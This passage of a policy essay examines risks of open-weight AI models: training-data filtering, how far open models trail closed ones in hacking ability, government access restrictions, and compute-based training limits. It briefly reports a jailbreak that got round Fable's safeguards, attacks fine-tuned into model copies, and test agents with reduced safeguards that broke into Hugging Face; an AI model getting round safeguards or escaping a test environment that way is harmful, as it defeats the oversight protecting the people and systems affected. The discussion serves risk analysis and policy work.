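A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, so that there is nothing to uncover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about that material, but they matched the others on unrelated tasks. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens (words and parts of words) of the missing material, about as much text as two thousand novels. Even after 10,000 steps the models had recovered only part of the knowledge, whereas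 safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few dozen steps.

These results are the best available for any safeguard in an open-weight model, but two things limit how far they apply to K3. The models tested had 6.9 billion weights, about one four-hundredth as many as K3, and a larger model may learn the missing material faster or work it out from related science that the filter let through. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if somebody put it into the prompt, for example with a search tool. Filtering therefore helps most against attackers who don't know what to look up, since a group with a trained biologist could supply the missing papers itself.

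Moonshot has tried filtering the training data of a near-frontier model. In October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to release the weights by 4 November. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found during development that the text and practice tasks used in the later stages of training included hacking material, which it removed while keeping general programming. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%.

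The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro still succeeded at four out of five. The Indian Express reported that it also outperformed the original K3. Filtering seems to work much less well for hacking than for biology. Making a pathogen requires specific facts that a developer can leave out, whereas attacking software takes the same skills as writing and repairing it, which Moonshot's customers pay for.

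Moonshot compared two versions of a full-size model, so its result reflects the effect of filtering at that scale. But it did not report how well K3.1 Pro scores after further training on hacking, and the effect of further training was the main question in *Deep Ignorance*. Nobody has yet published an experiment that makes a serious attempt to restore what filtering removed from a model of K3's size.

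Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can at least estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that even this copy was weaker in both fields than OpenAI's closed model o3, and the company released gpt-oss. Such a test helps only if the developer is willing to withhold the weights when the result is bad. Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That policy would still permit an open-weight model as good at hacking as the best closed one.

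### How many months behind?

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from three to ten months. They differ more because the groups measured different things at different times than because the groups disagree about the models.

Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, found that the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one from January to May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which that model would have been level with the best closed one. Epoch counted the models as level if the open one might plausibly be as good, given the uncertainty in the scores. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months. Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6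 in April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released that November). The margins of error are several points wide, so whether K2.6 had caught up with Gemini 3 Pro depends on how much uncertainty one allows for.

The lag also depends on the skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched a US model from six months earlier in general ability and one from four months earlier in hacking. AISI found a lag of four months on short hacking tasks and almost seven on long attacks through a simulated network. It had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models from 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported that the firm Lyptus Research estimated the lag at 5.7 months.

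The lag also depends on when it is measured. It is shortest on the day a strong open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one. AISI counted from GLM-5.2's release, whereas Epoch's four months is an average over days when the lag was short and days when it was long. A sudden advance in closed models also lengthens the lag. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 had not matched them. By October, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put its lag at six to seven months.

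Most of these figures probably understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers train towards the public ones. Some may also have learned from closed models' answers in a way that improves their test scores more than their real work. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, suspected this of K3 and estimated that it was at least four months behind, more likely six. Closed developers also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so outsiders can't include them in these comparisons.

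A lead of a few months matters when abilities grow this fast. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, a model four months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 times as long, and one seven months ahead 2.8 times as long.

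Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. If that still holds, a hobbyist who cannot rent 24 H100s waits a few months longer for similar capabilities than a criminal group that can.

### What defenders can do with the lead

The lag gives defenders some time in which they have better AI than most attackers. Mozilla used this time well. In early 2026 it searched the code of its Firefox browser with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and fixed 22 security flaws. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes how it then got early access to Mythos Preview, which found another 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in a single release. Mozilla concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". In April it fixed 423 flaws in all, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox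 finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla made these fixes before anyone could download an open-weight model with Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits.

The search did not find everything. In October 2026 Epoch published an experiment in which GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox through flaws whose fixes had not yet reached users. Fixes appear first in Firefox's public code, where the changed lines show an attacker where the flaw is. Epoch gave the model one version of the browser and the public code changes made since. The model picked out the security fixes and combined several flaws into an attack that could read any file on a victim's computer once the victim opened a web page.

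GLM 5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI. A Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), adds that the model took between 12 and 48 hours to build each attack. Each attack also used an unpublished flaw, which the model found again every time. Mozilla fixed the flaw on 27 October after Epoch reported it. Mozilla's large clean-up in the spring had either missed the flaw or happened before it was introduced.

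The same method failed against Chrome, even after Epoch had spent about $100,000. The best open-weight model can therefore still fail to break a well-defended program, though a later model may do better.

An attacker can build an exploit from a published fix long before users receive the update. Anthropic found a median of 19 days between the publication of a Firefox fix and the release that contained it. If a working attack takes two days to build, users are exposed for more than two weeks. In Anthropic's experiment with 18 Firefox fixes, Mythos Preview turned eight into working exploits. The first was ready within an hour, 18 days before the fixed browser came out, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits*. Mozilla could remove most of this delay by publishing fixes and updates on the same day. That would be inconvenient for an open project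 whose volunteers work in public, but it would not require controlling any AI model.

Software is harder to protect when thousands of separate owners have to update it. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the release, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of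 mass attacks.

The PHP episode is mildly encouraging. Defenders with closed models found the flaws first, and the large sites reacted within days. But five days is a short time, and stolen data often comes to light much later. Many small sites have no one who installs updates promptly, so the flaws there stay open however early someone else finds them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model leaves out this delay.

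Open-weight models also help some of these defenders. Moonshot argues that these models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A hospital that doesn't want to send its code to an outside company can run K3 on its own servers. This benefit is real, but each hospital still has to search its software and install the repairs, and an attacker can succeed by finding one that hasn't.

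In December 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a simulated company network that had modern protections and no deliberate way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run, and a typical run of the newer one cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and a wrongly configured router made the start easier than AISI intended. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, anyone could be able to download one with this ability around the middle of 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

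All these measurements concern hacking, where a defender can fix a flaw once and send the fix to everyone. A few months help defenders much less in biology, because a vaccine takes months to develop and longer to give to everyone, and it protects only against the virus it was made for. Transformer reported that AISI found non-experts with access to AI models were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet.

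## Government limits on who may receive a finished model

While a developer has the only copy of a model's weights, a government can decide who may receive them or use the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, no government can take them back. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. In October, China drafted a list of AI technologies that its companies could not send abroad freely. Neither measure limited what a company may train.

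### The order on Mythos and Fable

Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable model and was very good at exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, which the company had released to the public a few days earlier, was essentially the same model with extra safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either model, including those who worked for Anthropic. By midnight the company had switched off both models for every user, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank.

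The order did not forbid Americans to use the models. But Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Doing so would have meant checking identity documents for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The company also had good reason not to guess users' nationalities, because breaking export controls can mean up to 20 years in prison, as in the Super Micro case.

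The reported trigger for the order was a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards to reach the abilities of Mythos. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon found it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon. He said officials imposed the order only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

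Anthropic described a much more limited technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. This revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards, and none had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

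The department's letter gave no details, so outsiders could not tell which account was right. Amazon's report deserves some weight because Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, stood to lose from a shutdown. But if GPT-5.5 could do the same things, switching off Fable removed little danger, since an attacker could change models. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so a rule of withdrawing any model with one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. AISI's tests of safeguards support the first part of that argument.

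The department relaxed the order on 26 June and let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic's foreign employees regained access to Mythos at the same time. On 30 June the department withdrew the order, and Fable returned the next day with tighter safeguards.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, and to report any malicious activity to the government. It also agreed to work with officials on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Reuters saw (Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). These promises are loosely worded, but the one about future models matters because the original order named only two models, so a new one with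 the same abilities would have needed another letter.

### Does using a model count as an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. The department had already used them to stop sales of AI chips to China, but Rozenshtein describes this as the first time the government enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

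The order's legal basis was doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a regulation on military intelligence users from a limited set of countries, such as Russia and China. But the order covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, including civilians from countries outside that set.

The other difficulty is that a foreigner's use of Fable may not count as an export. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, and never receives the weights or the source code. The department had long treated cloud computing, including the rental of chips abroad, as a service outside its rules.

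The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers, much as the Stanford researchers did to imitate ChatGPT. If enough use can transfer some of a model's abilities, letting someone use the model starts to resemble exporting it. This argument is unconvincing, according to Harvard Law Review, because the same rules let companies give foreigners in the United States a compiled program, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct some of its source code.

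Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority plausible. The rules define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which could include a model's answer about how to build a hacking tool. On this theory, the department would still have to explain why it blocked every answer rather than only the dangerous ones. It would have a stronger case for controlling the weights themselves, but that control would affect only the foreign employees who handle them, some of whom may be the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

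In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members did not think existing law covered it. One company sued over the order on 23 June. The department withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never decide the question. The weak legal basis did not slow Anthropic's compliance. A company with known offices and managers will usually comply with an order before contesting it.

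### Choosing the customers

OpenAI's customers, like Anthropic's, needed approval that month. OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and offered it only to a small group of vetted partners. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but he objected to "the government picking the customers".

In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that could grant and revoke licences. Under that plan, a developer would have had to pass tests set in advance, and could then mostly have chosen its own customers. In June 2026 officials instead decided who could have a model, and they published no criteria. Under that approach, a large bank with good contacts in Washington is likely to get access sooner than a small hospital, although the hospital may need more help with its security.

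Unpublished criteria also make it hard to rule out favouritism. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over a separate dispute, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. CEPA, a think tank, objected that the US and UK governments had both reviewed Fable before its launch, and that the Commerce Department then used a legal tool designed for foreign adversaries. This doesn't prove that the order was political, but outsiders could have checked the decision against the department's criteria if it had published them.

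Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with outside assessments and protection against arbitrary decisions. Woodward and Rogoyski note that an executive order in June created a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release. Congress has not yet passed a law granting the power to block them.

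### What allies learned

Businesses and government users in allied countries lost Fable without warning and usually had no claim under their contracts. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Christakis argued in *The Anthropic episode* that the order should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. That is probably right, since the order treated allies and rivals alike and briefly cut off Americans as well. But losing a tool it depends on harms a hospital whether or not anyone intended the harm.

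Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though Europe was an ally. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite encryption, which the United States treated as a munition in the 1990s. Those controls failed because the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had largely given them up by 2000.

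A model like Fable is more like GPS than encryption, because it runs on its developer's computers and a government can have it switched off. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, so encryption is the better comparison there. Fear of losing access to models like Fable may give countries a reason to adopt open-weight ones. Very few countries can afford to train frontier models, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise the rest to negotiate guaranteed access and keep open-weight models in reserve. This is sensible advice for a government worried about its hospitals and power stations, but it also increases demand for models that nobody can withdraw if criminals misuse them.

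Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski warned that China could restrict future ones.

### China's list of technologies

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of export controls. Companies may not export technology the catalogue lists as prohibited, and they need a licence to export technology it lists as restricted. Six of the AI entries would be prohibited and 17 restricted, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

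The prohibited entries include AI that writes malicious code and keeps altering it to avoid detection, if it is capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also include models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category. The ministry's spokesperson said the hacking technology could endanger both China and humanity if non-state actors or malicious groups obtained it (谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). China's stated aim therefore overlaps with the worry about a single unconstrained system, although many of the other entries seem intended more to protect Chinese industry.

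Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) gives the restricted entries in English. They range from AI that finds software vulnerabilities to chip designs, methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips, and software that translates the languages of China's ethnic minorities. The most important one covers the weights, source code and architecture of large models. A model falls under it if it meets any one of these conditions:

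- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least two trillion weights
- it ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities.

The number of weights matters most for now. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, reported that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 operations by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four released Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had more than two trillion weights.

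A model can pass one test and not the other because many Chinese developers use a design in which only a small share of the model's weights are active for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token. Suppose a model has two trillion weights, uses 100 billion of them at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Training then takes 6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13, or about 1.8 × 10^25, operations, which is well below the limit. If all two trillion weights were active, the same training would take 3.6 × 10^26 operations and exceed it.

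Developers can avoid the size limit by building a model with slightly fewer than two trillion weights. The ranking test would cover some of these models, but the draft does not name a ranking body, and rankings often differ.

### Weights need a licence, online use does not

How a restricted model reaches foreign users would matter as much as what it can do. The ministry distinguishes the main routes in its explanation, which Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal both summarise.

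| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use the model through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| A lightweight version runs on the customer's own device | Outside the controls |
| A foreign customer receives the weights and runs the model | Licence required |
| The Chinese company runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Licence required, but automatic licensing may apply |
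| The company publishes the weights for anyone to download | Licence required, but automatic licensing may apply |
| Somebody has already published the technology | Outside the controls |

In June, the United States did almost the opposite when it stopped foreigners from using models whose weights never left Anthropic's computers. China's approach fits the ordinary idea of an export better, because a customer who receives the weights can keep using them whatever the developer or its government later decides. The approach also protects the income of Chinese companies that sell online access.

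The draft has a large gap as a defence against misuse. A company needs an ordinary licence to give one foreign customer a restricted model's weights, but it can expect an automatic licence if it publishes them for anyone to download. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, published in the state-run Global Times, describes this simplified procedure as "immediate approval upon filing". Publishing weights has won Chinese developers trust and users abroad, as ChinaTalk points out, so the government has a strong commercial reason to leave this route open.

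The gap might be smaller for prohibited technologies, since automatic licences apply only to restricted ones. But a general model that is good at hacking may not count as prohibited. For example, GLM-5.3 specialises in finding security flaws, which is on the restricted list.

### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

The licences will apply only once the revised catalogue takes effect, but since 16 October companies have had to register with China's commerce ministry before exporting anything on the draft list. They must give the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price (商务部, 2026). Registration is required when a company sells the technology to a foreign owner, licenses it for use abroad or itself comes under foreign control. Exports already under way must also be registered.

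ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with a temporary register like this, and thinks the government wants better data before it decides what to license. The rule on foreign control resembles the case of Manus, a start-up with Chinese roots that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed.

On 22 October a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading developers, had completed registration and the procedures for publishing models and licensing them abroad (The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026)). MiniMax confirmed that it had registered some recent and upcoming models (the Singapore newspaper 联合早报's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*). The post did not name the models or the destination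 countries (Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026)).

Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration is different from a licence, although some news outlets described the registration as approval in headlines. Both companies finished registering within a week of the announcement. That speed is encouraging for developers who want to publish, but it leaves little reason to think officials tested the models for dangerous abilities first.

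The draft is not final. Public comment closed on 15 November, and HSF Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 3 December. The controls exclude technology that is already public, so developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect.

### Registration of AI services inside China

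Since August 2023, China has required security assessments for generative AI services that are offered to the public in the mainland and could influence public opinion. Companies must also register the services' algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. Much of the assessment concerns what a chatbot may say, including about politics.

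This system gives the government a list of the companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China and a way to keep unregistered chatbots off the market. It exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A criminal group that runs a downloaded model on its own servers therefore does not have to register it.

### The days before publication

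A government has the most control over an open-weight model just before the developer publishes it. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model. During those eleven days, the Chinese government could probably have stopped the release as quickly as the US government stopped Fable. The British and American governments, whose institutes had already tested K3's hacking ability, had no authority over Moonshot.

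K3 is large enough that it would have needed a licence under Announcement 48, but Moonshot could have expected one almost immediately under the simplified procedure for open-weight models. If the ministry instead waited for a test like the one the two institutes ran, it would have a real chance of keeping a dangerous model's weights in China. Waiting would delay a release by a week or two, and Z.ai chose to hold back GLM-5.3 for that long.

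Governments can do little to restrict K3 now that it is public, and the American order did not affect published models. Anyone who lost access to Fable in June could have switched to a weaker open-weight model, and by the end of July they could have downloaded K3. Switching off a closed model is therefore most useful while no open-weight model can do the same harm, a period of months on the estimates given earlier.

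Limits on who receives a model also don't apply to the company that makes it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running inside OpenAI, in a test with reduced safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor isolation of the test environment, and argue that regulators focus too much on the terms on which companies release models and too little on how they run them.

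## A limit on training compute while the cost of training falls

A rule based on training compute applies before there is a finished model to withhold. American lawmakers have mostly set the threshold at 10^26 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a Korean War-era law to require companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were building a model above that threshold, SecurityWeek reported. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

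By then California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of models above the line assess the risks before release and keep the ability to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that a rule based on size could give the public a false sense of security, since a smaller model might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, that used the same line. It requires developers to publish reports on their safety testing and sets further requirements for those with over $500 million in revenue, according to MultiState (2025). New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. An amendment in March 2026 aligned it with California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

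None of these laws stops anyone from training a model. Even SB 1047 would not have created a licensing scheme or banned models above a certain size, as a California State Assembly analysis noted. A badly set threshold does limited damage when it only determines who must publish a report, but it matters much more in a bill like Sanders and Casar's, which would halt all training above 10^25 operations.

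### Counting the operations

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. A developer can estimate how many a training run uses with the earlier rule of about six per active weight for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, all of them active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That makes 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The developer can also estimate the total from the chips used and the length of the run.

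Outsiders often have none of the numbers needed to calculate a model's training compute. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates the compute from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and its estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. A government therefore has to rely on the developer's own count or inspect the data centre.

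Lawmakers chose compute as the measure because more of it generally makes a model more capable, and because developers know the figure before training starts. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends it mainly as a first filter for choosing which models to test more closely. The specific threshold of 10^26 is harder to justify. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls it arbitrary and notes that every model at the time fell below it, including some that were already useful for causing harm. But a threshold above the largest existing models is a reasonable way to catch the next generation, whose abilities are the hardest to predict. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25, which some models had already passed.

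The wording of a law can close some simple loopholes. California counts the compute used in the original training together with that used in any later fine-tuning or modification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). A developer therefore cannot stay below the compute threshold by splitting one long training run into two short ones.

### From one model to hundreds

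The first model known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. That May, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 models would have passed that threshold by the start of 2027, with 10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one. Companies reveal so little about their recent models that this projection is a better guide to the present number than any list. It leaves out unannounced models and counts all versions built on one training run as a single model.

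The number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations should keep rising. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast between 45 and 148 such models by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI expected more than 200 by the start of 2030. Training runs of this size are becoming routine for the largest companies. The biggest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. If all of it were used to train one model, it could do 10^26 operations in about two days.

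A regulator who can examine a dozen models a year will soon have too many to examine. Kumar and Manning consider a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They estimate that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But the threshold would rise as the largest run grew, so a model trained with 10^26 operations would no longer be covered after a few years, even though it would be as capable as when it was new.

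A fixed line has the opposite fault as well, which Anderljung and colleagues foresaw: as methods improve, the models below it become more capable.

### How fast does the compute needed for an ability fall?

Better data and better methods lower the compute needed for a given ability. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and their main estimates of the reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

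The low figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results from models released between 2012 and 2023, on tests of next-word prediction in two standard collections of text. They then fitted an equation to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger models and more data. They found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. This estimate covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, and leaves out the later stages, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

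*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a wider measure of ability, a single score built from many benchmarks. Better methods raised the score by 0.297 units a year when compute stayed the same, and multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised it by 0.168 units. A year of better methods therefore raised the score as much as multiplying compute by about 6 (e^(0.297/0.168)). Other reasonable ways of doing the calculation gave estimates from no progress to 50-fold a year.

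The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of more capable AI. For each of several levels of ability, MIRI identified the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. Individual lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, because some depend on only a handful of models. MIRI's overall guess for the coming year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

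In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that Grok-3 and Llama 3.1 had used so much compute to make up for inefficient methods that any later model looked like a huge improvement. Removing both models lowered the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16. The critic also suspected that newer models were better prepared for the tests, but he accepted that 3-fold was too low. He predicted that one level of ability, which had taken 3.8 × 10^24 operations in September 2025, could be reached with 3 × 10^23 a year later, and MIRI's author thought this quite likely.

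Much of the gap between the estimates comes from what they measure. Ho and colleagues measured progress in pre-training methods. MIRI measured how quickly someone can catch up with an existing ability, which includes gains from later stages of training and from copying stronger models. A determined actor doesn't need to invent anything, so the speed of catching up is the better measure here, and the true rate is probably well above 3-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates about 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

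Some evidence suggests that small developers gain less than these averages imply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared old and new methods in small training runs. They could account for less than a 100-fold efficiency gain at that scale, whereas Ho and colleagues' figures implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. The rest of the gain seems to appear only in larger runs. Epoch AI gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 compared with an older design at 10^15 operations and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16.

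If this pattern holds, part of the apparently steady invention comes from a few good ideas that help more as companies use more compute. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and applying the results to modern models means extrapolating by at least five powers of ten. The pattern also offers little reassurance about someone who can use 10^24 operations, since a training run that large would get most of the benefit.

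### What the estimates imply for the line

If the compute needed for an ability falls r-fold a year, it falls tenfold in

1 / log10(r) years

Suppose some dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to train today. The table gives the time until smaller training runs can produce it. The last column is for about 3.5 × 10^21 operations, which one H100 can do in 100 days.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Until 10^25 is enough | Until 10^24 is enough | Until one H100 is enough |
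|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 9.4 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 4.5 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years | 2.5 years |

At the rental price of $3 per chip-hour used earlier for Kimi K3, 10^26 operations cost about $209 million, 10^25 cost $21 million and 10^24 cost $2 million. Almost no one except large companies and states could afford $209 million, but many ordinary companies could afford $2 million, as could a successful criminal group. A compute threshold is therefore much more useful if the compute needed to train a given system takes four years to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 operations than if it takes one.

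The later columns are the least reliable, because they assume that progress continues at the same rate in ever smaller runs. The table also assumes that the actor has the new methods. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, though others publish theirs, and the actor still has to employ people who can make them work.

Epoch AI found that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has also grown by about 49% a year since 2023. Cheaper chips let more people afford to train a given model, but they don't bring it under a compute limit, because training it still takes the same number of operations. Combined with a 3-fold annual fall in the compute needed, they cut the cost of reaching a given ability 4.5-fold each year, so the cost falls tenfold in a year and a half instead of two years. If the compute needed falls 60-fold instead, cheaper chips make little difference.

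SB 1047 shows how cheaper chips can undo a law whose threshold is partly in dollars. The bill covered a model only if the computing power used to train it also cost more than $100 million, and only the legislature could have changed that figure. If chip rental prices fell as fast as chips improve, the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations would drop below $100 million in under two years, and the bill would no longer have covered the resulting model.

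Epoch AI also estimated in September 2026 that the cost of running models, as opposed to training them, has been falling about 13-fold a year for a given benchmark score. For example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The rate varies greatly with the task, and Epoch AI has elsewhere put it at anything from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. These figures measure how cheaply people can use an ability once somebody has trained a model that has it, not the size of the smallest training run that could produce it.

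### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, saves compute because the stronger model has already been trained to produce those answers. An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's performance and took about 3% as much compute to train. If the same saving were possible with a frontier model, which is far from certain, somebody could use 3 × 10^24 operations to copy most of the abilities of a model trained with 10^26.

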